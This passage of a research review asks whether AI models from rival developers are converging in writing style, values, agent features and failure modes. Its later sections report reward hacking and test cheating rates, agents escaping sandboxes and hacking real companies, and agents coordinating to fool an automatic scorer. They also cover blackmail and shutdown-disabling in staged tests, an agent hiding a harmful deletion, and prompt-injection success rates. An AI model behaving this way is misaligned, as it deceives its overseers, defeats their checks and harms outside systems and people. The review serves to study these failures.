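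Since all nine models were on the market at the same time, the 0.763 cannot show whether personas are converging.

The study makes one comparison over time, between OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later GPT-5.1. "Poetic" fell from 29th place to 124th, and "patient" rose from 79th to 17th. The two models' rankings correlated at 0.831, which is lower than the correlation between GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. This hints at convergence between the developers, but GPT-4o may have been just as close to the Claude models of its day. Checking that would require testing one of those models.

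Developers can all change their models in the same direction without the models becoming more alike. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested how 45 models respond when a user seeks agreement. Each question had two reasonable answers, such as Luna or Willow as a name for a cat. The test compared a neutral question with a leading one, such as "Luna is the better choice, right?"

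| Models | Effect of the leading question, oldest | Effect of the leading question, newest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | +4 points | −28 points |
| Claude | +7 points | −32 points |
| Qwen | +16 points | −11 points |

The earliest models endorsed the user's choice slightly more often when the user pressed for it, while the latest models endorse it much less often when pressed. All three lines moved in the same direction, but they did not converge, since the gap between the highest and lowest grew from 12 points to 21.

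### Three years of creative answers

The best-designed study of change over time covers writing, not personas. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 68 models that 12 developers released between March 2023 and July 2026. They grouped the models into nine release periods and compared each model only with other developers' models from the same period.

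They measured likeness with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate program computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The distance between two answers is 0 if their embeddings point in the same direction and close to 1 if the answers are unrelated.

One task was a standard psychological test of creativity, which asks for unusual uses for ten everyday objects, such as a shoe or a hammer. The average distance between developers' models on this test fell from about 0.50 in the earliest period to below 0.40 in the latest. The other task used 100 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots. The distance on these requests fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32, mostly since 2025.

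Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time picking one model at random to represent each family in each period. The distance fell every time on both tasks, so the result does not depend on which models they picked. It could still depend on the ten objects, which stayed the same throughout.

The larger fall has at least two possible causes besides the models' ideas becoming more alike. First, the researchers computed one embedding for a model's whole list of uses. If newer models all write longer and tidier lists, their embeddings may be closer even when the uses differ. Patel and colleagues leave checks on response length to future work. Second, the set of developers changed, because few companies had released models in 2023. If newcomers built models much like the existing ones, the average distance would fall even if no two established developers had moved closer.

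The fall on ordinary requests is probably the better guide to what users see, and it amounts to only about 5% in three years.

### One-word answers

For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models from more than twenty developers to name a tree, a tool, a cheese and so on, in one word. Each model answered each of the 96 prompts eight times. The study doesn't use embeddings, and it counts two answers as alike only if they are the same word.

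The models agreed closely. When asked for a tree, they answered "oak" 95% of the time. When Parikh let them pick any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". That word ranked only 113th by frequency in ordinary writing among the 122 different words the models gave, so they don't pick it simply because it is common in the text they learn from. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* reports that models also agree when asked in other languages, though the favourite varies by language. In Japanese and Polish, for example, it is the word for "cat".

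Models that don't give the most common answer usually give the same alternative. When a model named a condiment other than ketchup, it named mustard 91% of the time. In an earlier version with 44 models, Parikh asked for an unusual fruit, and 44% of the answers were durian.

The census also includes a comparison with people, which most studies of this kind lack. Psychologists have recorded the first example that people think of in many categories, and 20 of those categories match Parikh's. In 18 of them, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' replies but 36% of people's. For instance, oak was the first tree that 31% of people thought of.

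The comparison is rough, because the people listed as many examples as they could while the models gave only one. The people were also American students from around 2004, and a more varied group would probably have given a wider range of answers. Countries were an exception that shows how narrow the group was, since 66% of the students named the United States while the models' answers were spread across Japan, France, Canada and others.

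Evidence of a trend is much weaker. Parikh scores each model by how improbable its answers are, given the answers of all the others. By this measure, GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conformist from one release to the next. Claude models did too for a while, and Claude Opus 4.5 is the most conformist of all 105 models, but several newer Claude models give less typical answers. For example, Claude Fable 5 names gouda as its cheese and mango as its fruit in all eight tries, while most models say cheddar and apple.

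The census is strong evidence that models make similar default choices, but poor evidence that those choices have become more similar over time. Across six major developers, newer models initially appeared more conformist, but the newest releases include many small, fast models, which may be more conformist for other reasons. When Parikh compared small models only with small ones and flagships only with flagships, the correlation shrank from −0.27 to −0.12, which could easily be chance. The score also compares each model with models of every age, not only with its contemporaries.

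### The Artificial Hivemind and its critics

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) make the best-known claim that different models write alike. They tested more than 70 models and described 25 in detail, collecting 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. Average similarity between two models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 on an embedding scale where 1 means identical in meaning.

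In one striking example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to advertise a range of iPhone cases, and their answers shared several other phrases. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto word for word, but because they come from the same developer, that match isn't evidence that rivals' models have become alike.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object mainly to the baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared their results only with the similarity of answers to different requests, which is about 0.11. Those answers can be as unrelated as a blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph about oxygen in the air, so almost any two sensible answers to the same request will be far more similar. Jiang and colleagues themselves note that pairs of answers to different requests are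 not a matched baseline.

Schaeffer and colleagues looked for a more demanding one. They selected pairs of the original models' answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified different ideas both by grouping the embeddings and by having an AI model label each answer. They then counted how many pairs had a similarity above 0.8, the original study's main threshold for strong similarity.

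| Pairs of answers | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Different requests | about 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas | 20% to 32% |
| Same request, same model, any ideas | 61% |

A high score can therefore mean only that two models answered the same question in roughly the same format. But the original pairs passed the threshold two to three times as often as the baseline pairs, which had different ideas, so the shared question and format don't explain all of the similarity.

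However, the 61% comes from repeated answers by the same model, so it is good evidence that models repeat themselves but weaker evidence that rival models resemble each other. Average similarity between different models ranges from 0.71 to 0.82, while pairs with different ideas already have a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The least similar models in the study are hardly above that level.

Another of the original measurements compares models directly. Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 answers to a request, 50 from each of 25 models, and picked out the 50 most alike. These came from about 8 models on average. The number would be one if every model had a style entirely its own, and about 22, by Schaeffer and colleagues' estimate, if the models were indistinguishable. The models therefore overlap, but each model's answers are still fairly distinctive.

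The dispute also covers the study's most famous example, in which 25 models wrote metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues reported two main groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. The reanalysis used a larger set of the original answers and found rivers in 90% and weavers in about 3%, with many rarer images making up the rest. The corrected description doesn't make the models look more inventive. But time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so the example exaggerates how uniform models are in general.

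Nobody yet knows whether people's answers would vary more than the models' do. People have compared time to a river since ancient times, and a large group might choose that metaphor nearly as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but did not use the responses because they suspected that AI had written most of them. Parikh's comparison suggests that people would vary more, but it involved naming a tree, which is a much simpler task than writing a metaphor.

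Some of the uniformity also seems to be a default that a different prompt can change. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas did not clearly rise.

### Similar meanings in different words

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared embedding similarity scores with people's ratings to see what embeddings miss. Across 90 pairs of answers, embedding scores had a correlation of 0.42 with people's ratings of similarity in meaning, and no significant correlation with their ratings of similarity in form. In one of the paper's examples, two answers had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but people rated their overall similarity only 2 out of 5 because the answers differed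 in content, length and layout.

The researchers therefore compared 18 models on 25 measures, including vocabulary, grammar, length, use of lists and stock openings. To put these on one scale, they calculated

N = (*random* − *between*) / (*random* − *within*).

Here *within* is the average distance between two answers from the same model to the same request, *between* is the average distance between two models' answers to the same request, and *random* is the average distance between answers picked at random from the whole collection. N is 1 when two models' answers differ no more than two answers from the same model, and 0 when they differ as much as answers picked at random.

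For overall meaning, the distance was 0.101 within a model, 0.176 between models and 0.895 at random, which gives an N of 0.905. N was only 0.341 and 0.505 on two measures of shared wording, and about 0.1 for stock openings and closings. Qiu and colleagues conclude that models say similar things in different words.

The size of that contrast depends on the formula. Random pairs mostly answer different requests, so their distance in meaning is very large, which pushes N towards 1. This is the weak baseline that Schaeffer and colleagues criticized. If the most distant pairs instead answered the same request and were 0.3 apart, for example, N for meaning would be about 0.62. Qiu and colleagues recommend using N only to rank the measures, and they use the plain distances to study change over time.

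For that, they took one downloadable model a year from each of five families, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen, IBM's Granite, OLMo and GLM, from 2024 to 2026. Distances between families changed as follows:

| Measure | Change, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Overall meaning, by embedding | −10% |
| Use of lists | −40% |
| Content, sentence by sentence | +10% |
| Response length | +32% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +78% |
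| Stock closings | +169% |

The models' answers became more similar in overall meaning, which agrees with Patel and colleagues' result. But on 14 of the 21 measures that changed clearly, the models moved apart. They increasingly lay out their answers the same way, but their sentences have become less similar. A study that used only embeddings would therefore report convergence and miss the divergence that word counts and sentence comparisons show.

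Individual models also became more predictable. The similarity between a model's answers to the same request changed clearly on 22 measures, and it increased on 17 of them. Someone who used only one of these models might notice more repetition and think that all AI writing was becoming the same, even though the models were becoming easier to tell apart.

This test covers only small downloadable models, and their sizes varied from year to year. The flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may have changed differently. Even so, the results make it hard to say that AI writing in general has converged.

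### Shared values and open disagreements

Studies of values also reach different conclusions, partly because their questions differ in kind. *Utility Engineering* (2025) inferred models' preferences from many choices and found that larger models had more similar preferences than smaller ones. The researchers suspected that overlapping pre-training data was the cause. Because they compared models by size rather than date, the result is a reason to expect convergence as models grow, but it doesn't show that models have converged over time.

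The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* applies a similar method to models from 2026, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. It makes each model choose between two people, companies or countries, for example by asking which country's growing influence it would welcome more. Parikh describes the resulting rankings as nearly identical. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) also finds that the most capable models cluster around a single profile of values. But it finds that values differ between successive releases from the same developer, so the clustering may not last.

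Broad surveys find that models agree on many questions but clearly differ on others. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave eight models from six developers two questionnaires that psychologists designed for people. On basic beliefs, such as whether the world is safe or dangerous, the models differed less from one another than people do. On a longer questionnaire with 119 possible positions, they agreed on about half, including favouring cooperation and describing the social order as unjust. Only DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, both Chinese, endorsed collectivism. Lopez-Sola and colleagues warn that the eight models are not independent cases.

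The Economist found a similar mixture when it put questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, to 25 models. Most of the models were more secular than the public in most countries and valued personal freedom more, but they disagreed about politics. Grok mostly agreed that very rich people usually deserve their success, ChatGPT partly agreed, Claude partly disagreed and DeepSeek disagreed outright. The blog post *More biases of AI models* (2026) includes long extracts.

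The largest collection of disagreements comes from *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, which Anthropic published. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other and sent them to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In one request, an internet company asks whether it should charge poor communities less. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for the lower price, while GPT-4.1 stressed the need for profit.

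In more than 220,000 cases, at least two of the models differed meaningfully. In more than 70,000, some models favoured a value that others opposed. Some of the differences followed company lines:

- Claude models gave more weight to ethical responsibility and intellectual honesty. They also refused requests up to seven times as often as other models, usually with an explanation and an alternative.
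- OpenAI's models favoured efficiency. Its o3 model was the most likely to refuse without explanation.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok more often emphasised emotional depth.

All the models refused more often when a request suggested a risk of child grooming, so their differences have limits.

These counts make the models look more different than they usually are. Twelve models form 66 pairs, and a request counts among the 220,000 if even one pair differs. The researchers also wrote the requests to provoke conflict and drew the company profiles only from cases with high disagreement. Their list of values came from conversations with Claude, and Claude models did most of the scoring, which may have made Claude look more different from the rest. The test is good evidence that developers' models have different priorities when values clash, but it does not measure how often values clash in ordinary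 use.

Some of the differences are probably deliberate. The essay *Differentiation and personality in AI models* borrows the word "schismogenesis" from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who used it for groups that grow apart by reacting to each other. Elon Musk built Grok as a rebellious alternative to cautious assistants. When early testers found its politics close to ChatGPT's, Musk promised to change them, and later versions moved closer to the views in his posts. Anthropic made a carefully written character part of what it sells. The essay concedes that rivals also copy each other and that much of their technology converges, but argues that when abilities become common, companies profit by standing for something no one else does.

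If that is right, the same market could make models more alike in ability and less alike in character. This is consistent with Hendrycks's version of the selection theory, in which different models survive wherever customers want different things.

The essay offers examples instead of measurements, but other studies give it some support. It describes xAI and Mistral as companies that define themselves against the leaders, and in Krishna and colleagues' ranking, their models were among the three that leaned furthest towards creative traits. But light post-training could also explain why a model is distinctive, since Parikh found that models with little post-training give the most unusual answers.

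Developers who want a distinctive character do not always get it. In The Economist's survey, Grok models were closer to the centre than their rivals on economic questions, but just as liberal on social ones. *Why AI Systems Can't Help Developing Personalities* (Pillay, 2026) describes a character that nobody seems to have planned. In a long-running experiment where AI agents from several developers share weekly tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro became convinced that its computer was faulty, dropped out of a chess tournament and appointed itself the group's historian. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed polite throughout, and DeepSeek's agent sounded more robotic.

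Most studies that find models alike use a single reply to a single prompt. Pillay's example is only an anecdote, but it suggests such tests may miss differences that emerge over days of work.

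## How far agent features and failure modes have converged

It is easier to trace how agent features spread than how verbal habits do, because developers announce new features. It is clear, for example, whether a product can operate a computer, and the date it first could is usually public. Failure modes are harder to trace because companies rarely publicize them. Almost everything known about them comes from tests and from accidents during tests.

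### Who shipped what first

Seven features account for much of the difference between the chatbots of 2023 and the agents of 2026:

- Reasoning before answering: the model writes out its working, often at length, before it replies.
- Computer use: the model looks at a screen, moves the pointer and types.
- Terminal coding agents: the model works in a programmer's command line, where it edits files and runs tests.
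- The Model Context Protocol (MCP): a common format for connecting models to outside tools, so that one connector works with every model that supports it.
- Skills: folders of instructions that an agent opens when a task calls for them.
- Memory: the assistant carries facts about a user from one conversation to the next.
- Teams of agents: several copies of a model work on one job at the same time.

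The dates below are those of the developers' own announcements, including previews and prototypes.

| Feature | First | Second | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | OpenAI, Feb 2024 | Google, Nov 2024 | xAI, Apr 2025; Anthropic, Sep 2025 |
| Reasoning | OpenAI, Sep 2024 | DeepSeek, Nov 2024 | Google, Dec 2024; Anthropic, Feb 2025 |
| Computer use | Anthropic, Oct 2024 | Google, Dec 2024 | OpenAI, Jan 2025 |
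| MCP | Anthropic, Nov 2024 | OpenAI, Mar 2025 | Google, Apr 2025 |
| Terminal coding agent | Anthropic, Feb 2025 | OpenAI, Apr 2025 | Google, Jun 2025; Alibaba, Jul 2025 |
| Teams of agents | Anthropic, Apr 2025 | xAI, Jul 2025 | Moonshot, Jan 2026 |
| Skills | Anthropic, Oct 2025 | OpenAI, Dec 2025 | Google, Jan 2026 |

"First" here means first among companies that train leading models. The startup Cognition announced a coding agent, Devin, almost a year before Anthropic released Claude Code. The term "teams of agents" also covers different designs. Anthropic's research tool has a lead agent that divides up a question, while xAI's version sets several agents on the same problem and compares their answers.

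The second developer typically followed the first by two months. Two months is shorter than the fastest cycle of training and deployment in Lo and Zhao's estimate, so a company that followed so quickly had probably started work before its rival's announcement or built the feature into the software around an existing model. Either way, it had little time to lose customers first, so the timing fits foresight and imitation better than a process in which models without the feature slowly lost customers. But fear of losing customers may well have hurried the followers.

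Memory is the exception, because Anthropic added it 19 months after OpenAI. Keeping notes about a user is not especially hard technically, so the delay was probably a choice. If many customers had been leaving for assistants that remembered them, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to move faster.

### Copied, or built separately?

Arbitrary details help distinguish copying from separate work. An Anthropic skill is a folder containing a file called SKILL.md, and OpenAI's coding agent looks for a file of the same name. Two teams might independently decide to give agents written instructions, but they would be very unlikely to choose the same file name by chance. MCP is an even clearer case because its purpose is to give everyone the same format. Anthropic published it for anyone to adopt, and in December 2025 handed it to a foundation it had co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company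 Block. Each feature has a single origin, regardless of how many developers now support it.

A shared format also spreads because other people already use it. Once toolmakers have written hundreds of connectors for MCP, a developer gains by supporting it even if its own format is just as good. MCP's success as a protocol therefore does not show that models with MCP beat models without it. Nor did MCP displace OpenAI's earlier scheme, ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI retired in April 2024, seven months before MCP appeared.

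Coding agents have spread in more than one way. Alibaba adapted Qwen Code from the published code of Google's Gemini CLI, which is a close software equivalent of biological inheritance. The agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are separate programs, but each reads a file of standing instructions about the user's project, named CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and GEMINI.md respectively. One would expect the same function with different details if each company had come up with the feature independently, but also if two of them had seen it in a rival's product and rebuilt it.

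Reasoning before answering is the feature that developers most plausibly developed separately, at least in part. OpenAI showed what its first reasoning model could do but kept the training method and raw reasoning private, and DeepSeek and Google had their own reasoning models within three months. But they could draw on earlier research. Google researchers had published evidence in 2022 that models solve more problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps. DeepSeek then published its training method in January 2025, a month before Anthropic released its first reasoning model.

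### Alike, then different, then alike

Whether developers have converged on these features depends on the starting date. In January 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were identical on this list because none of them offered any of the seven features. By the end of October 2024, OpenAI had memory and reasoning, Anthropic had computer use and Google still had none. By January 2026, all three had at least six. They clearly converged after October 2024, but their similarity hardly changed between January 2024 and January 2026.

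A new feature sets its developer apart until the others catch up, and market selection can act on the feature only during that time. For most of the seven features, the first rival took two to four months to catch up.

The list also leaves out features that one developer tried and nobody copied. It includes only features that everyone now has, so it was bound to show convergence. A fair estimate of how strongly agents converge would take every feature developers launched in, say, 2024 and count how many had spread two years later.

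### Every model cheats

The best-documented shared failure is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score on a task without doing what was intended. For example, a coding agent that cannot fix a bug might rewrite the test that detects it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, looked for cheating in its hacking exercises. In each exercise, a model has to break into a practice system and find hidden text while staying within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to break the rules at least sometimes. Some searched the internet for the answer, and others attacked a machine that was not the target. When asked about their cheating afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time.

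*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) makes a narrower claim than its title suggests. AISI checked only five models, and those it names all come from OpenAI and Anthropic.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. Under the ordinary instructions, all but one of the models cheated. On average, the models appeared to pass 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating inflated some models' results as much as fivefold.

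Kouremetis then told the models not to cheat, and in the strictest version listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Under that version, eight of the 22 models still passed tasks by cheating, and the prompt made four models cheat more often. Models that had looked alike under loose instructions therefore looked quite different once the rules were strict.

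### How often they cheat

A finding that every model cheats says little about how similar the models are, because a rare behaviour will turn up eventually if the testers keep going. If a model cheats in 0.8% of runs, the chance of seeing it happen at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.008)^*n*

after *n* independent runs. That is about 55% after 100 runs and 98% after 500. A model that cheats in 62.8% of runs will almost certainly do it within the first five. A test that asks only whether a model ever cheats would eventually put both in the same category.

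Those two rates are real. They are the lowest and highest in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of public results that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its cheating figure is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, and covers 20 models. Some of the results are as follows:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
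|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Claude Opus 5.5's true cheating rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 1.2% and 7.8%, so the order of the best few models is uncertain, but the gap between them and Grok 4.7 is far too large to be sampling error.

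Two of Google's models have cheating rates almost as far apart as any two in the tracker. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. Anthropic's rate fell by ten percentage points between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. There are some company patterns, since OpenAI and Anthropic took the seven best places, but a developer can clearly change how often its models cheat from one release to the next.

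The newest flagships may be converging on low rates of cheating. GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon are within about seven percentage points of one another, while Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are almost 49 points apart. But the older two are poorly matched, because one is a large model and the other a cheap Flash model. Rates close to zero also look more alike than they are, as scores close to 100% do. Neon's rate is only seven points above Astra's, but Neon cheated ten times as often.

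A developer may do well on one kind of failure and badly on another. Google's newest models are behind on cheating but ahead on resisting prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in, for example, a web page, so that an agent reading the page obeys them. 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tracker, gives Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon the best results, with attackers succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time across 15 kinds of attack. Attackers succeeded 64.7% of the time against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% of the time against a model from Nvidia.

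Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private tests to AI developers, so it has some conflict of interest. It publishes the results for each model and type of task, which at least lets others look for favouritism.

### Four developers and one faulty test

Within weeks of one another in the summer of 2026, Anthropic, Google and Meta each confirmed that a model had entered real organisations' computer systems during a cybersecurity test. Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Gemini models entered three companies' systems in May.

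The similar breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are weak evidence of convergence, because the same outside company, Irregular, was testing the developers' models. Meta blamed a misconfiguration that let its model reach the internet, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*. Anthropic gives the same reason for four incidents involving Claude. Irregular says the breaches at all four developers were one issue, as Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*.

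The same accident at four developers is an unusually clear case of Galton's problem, because a large part of the cause occurred only once. The incidents therefore cannot count as four independent signs that the market, or anything else, has pushed AI models towards breaking into systems.

The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real systems, but not why each of them used that access. They may share a tendency to use whatever access they find.

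The Claude incidents show how much that readiness can vary under similar conditions. Anthropic had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking, as is normal in such tests, and the models were told they had no internet access. One model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. Another tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded it was a replica, and stopped when it discovered the mistake. Claude Mythos 5 continued despite considerable evidence that it was affecting real systems.

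When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The newer models always correctly described their surroundings as simulated before acting, so the 30% rate may not show what they would do in a real system.

Such incidents were also rare. In its first search, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Many of the runs it reviewed probably never had a working connection, so the rate among those that did could be much higher.

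Irregular's mistake cannot be the whole explanation, because similar incidents happened elsewhere. AISI deliberately allowed internet access in its tests, and models from Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorised actions there too. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment that was meant to be sealed, then attacked Hugging Face. Faisal reports that around 1,200 of them had exchanged messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer.

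The absence of such reports from other developers is weak evidence that they had no similar incidents. Google had decided that its incidents did not require public disclosure and confirmed them only in September, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). A smaller developer that never checked its records would not know of any incidents to disclose.

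### Self-preservation and power-seeking

Hendrycks's list of traits that might evolve more than once includes self-preservation and power-seeking, and researchers have tested the first across several developers' models.

The best-known results are from 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic had models act as an email assistant at a fictional company. The assistant learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models simple tasks and warned them that the computer might shut down before they finished. Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes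 disabled the shutdown mechanism. In one setup, this happened in 97% of runs.

Models from rival developers shared the behaviour in these situations, but the situations were artificial. Lynch and colleagues designed theirs so that blackmail was almost the only way for the assistant to avoid replacement. In the shutdown test, the models had to stay switched on to finish the task, which makes it hard to distinguish a drive to survive from a drive to complete the work.

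The 2026 incidents point towards agents pursuing their assigned tasks rather than seeking power. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had goals beyond the assigned exercise, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight, and in some cases the model tried to stop the task. OpenAI's agents coordinated on a large scale, which looks more like power-seeking, but they did it to get a better score on a test.

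The catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases in which an agent both exceeded its instructions and deceived someone. In a few cases, the agent's actions were nearly as severe as those needed to set up a minimal system running outside human control. The agents appeared far from able to keep such a system running against a determined effort to shut it down.

Reports from ordinary users show a similar pattern. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents, which an AI model sorted into overlapping categories. About 43% describe overeagerness, 6.6% unauthorised access and 0.7% an agent modifying itself. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people report only what they notice, so the collection would miss subtle attempts to gain influence. But if self-preservation were widespread, more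 users would probably have run into agents that resisted being stopped.

The laboratory results support Hendrycks's expectation that self-preservation would appear in several developers' models, but not his explanation that such traits help a system spread. The models behaved this way in staged tests, and nobody has shown that resisting shutdown ever brought a model more customers or kept it on the market longer.

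### A by-product of scored tasks

Training is a simpler explanation for most of these failures. If the program that scores a task in reinforcement learning has a loophole, a model that exploits it gets the reward, and training reinforces that behavior. After thousands of such rewards, the model could learn that the score matters more than the rules, before any customer has used it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how researchers deliberately trained one of its larger models on 80 real training tasks that models had cheated on or could cheat on. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with the program that scored it. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree.

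This is stronger evidence about cause than any comparison of finished products, because the researchers changed the training and saw the behaviour change. It shows that scored tasks with loopholes are enough to produce a range of failures that look like separate traits. It doesn't prove that such tasks caused the incidents at other companies, and Anthropic does not think they are the only cause even of its own incidents.

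If every leading developer trains on scored tasks and some of those tasks have loopholes, every developer's models will cheat sometimes. How often they cheat will depend on how well each company finds and fixes the loopholes. That fits the evidence that cheating is nearly universal but varies enormously in frequency. AISI reaches a compatible conclusion. More capable models in its tests did not consistently cheat more or less, so it attributes much of the variation to the details of training.

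Competition may still contribute indirectly. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them, which resembles Hendrycks's account of companies dropping their safeguards under pressure. But Anthropic then froze changes to those tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems, so the pressure did not stop it from reviewing them.

Cheating could also help a model spread more directly. A model that cheats on a public test gets a better score, and customers who choose by scores may pick it. In Kouremetis's study, the advantage was as much as fivefold for some models. This would be market selection for a harmful trait, much as in Eicher's simulation of selection by a flawed test. Establishing this would require evidence that developers with inflated scores gained users, and that those users stayed after the model cheated on their own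 work.

Cheating can spread between agents without a market. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked on tasks and could see a record of what their teammates had submitted. When the record was empty, 33% cheated in the first round, compared with 94% after seeing a teammate's cheat that had passed. The cheat's success made some difference. When only its label changed, nearly every agent copied a cheat marked as accepted, but most also copied one marked as rejected.

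Cheating carried over to new problems. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Agents from different developers that share a workspace could therefore come to behave alike within hours, with no customer choosing between them. The change would last only as long as the agents could still read the record, unless a developer trained its next model on such records.

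## What shared data, training recipes and copying explain

Models from rival developers had common sources long before their agents shared a workspace. The developers all trained their base models on web text and used published methods in post-training, and some also trained on answers from a competitor's model.

### Favourite metaphors in base models

Much of the sameness in AI writing seems to exist before a developer turns the base model into an assistant. Fortier and colleagues looked for its origin in four downloadable models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of post-training. Two were versions of Tülu 3, built on Meta's Llama 3.1, and two were versions of OLMo 3, which has its own base model. Most of the similarity between a model's answers was present after training on example answers, and later stages added little. Requests that drew the most repetitive answers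 at one stage tended to do so at the next, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.99.

The example answers might have created this sameness or merely brought it out. To test this, the researchers trained a small Llama 3.1 base model on 950 general examples and 30 that showed how to write a metaphor. None of the 30 was about time, nostalgia, doubt, language or hope. When they asked the model for 100 metaphors on each of those topics, one image kept recurring for every topic except hope, where the answers were more varied. The examples contained none of these recurring images, so the images must have come from the base model.

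In further runs, the researchers added a single metaphor for each topic. Adding the image that the model already favoured raised that image to between 48% and 92% of the answers, while adding the sixth most common image brought it to only 1% to 12%. The model did not adopt an implausible image, such as time as a sandwich, until the researchers had repeated the example five to seven times. After a single example, 48% of the metaphors for time were still rivers.

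Fortier and colleagues conclude that example answers can amplify a habit but not introduce one. The repeated examples suggest that this is too strong. Seven copies are still fewer than 1% of the training examples, so a developer who wanted a model to have the sandwich habit could introduce it deliberately. But the experiment makes it unlikely that one stray example would give a model a strange habit. Commercial example sets can contain millions of answers, and the experiment doesn't show whether they would need seven copies of an odd example in total or seven per thousand examples.

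The researchers also tested base models directly, without any further training. When they asked for the end of a sentence such as "time is", Llama 3.1 gave images as different as a rubber band and a worm. When they put a cheerful offer of help before the sentence, as an assistant might, the answers narrowed sharply. The most common images in that setting were as follows:

| Topic | Llama 3.1 (Meta) | OLMo 3 (Ai2) | Qwen3 (Alibaba) |
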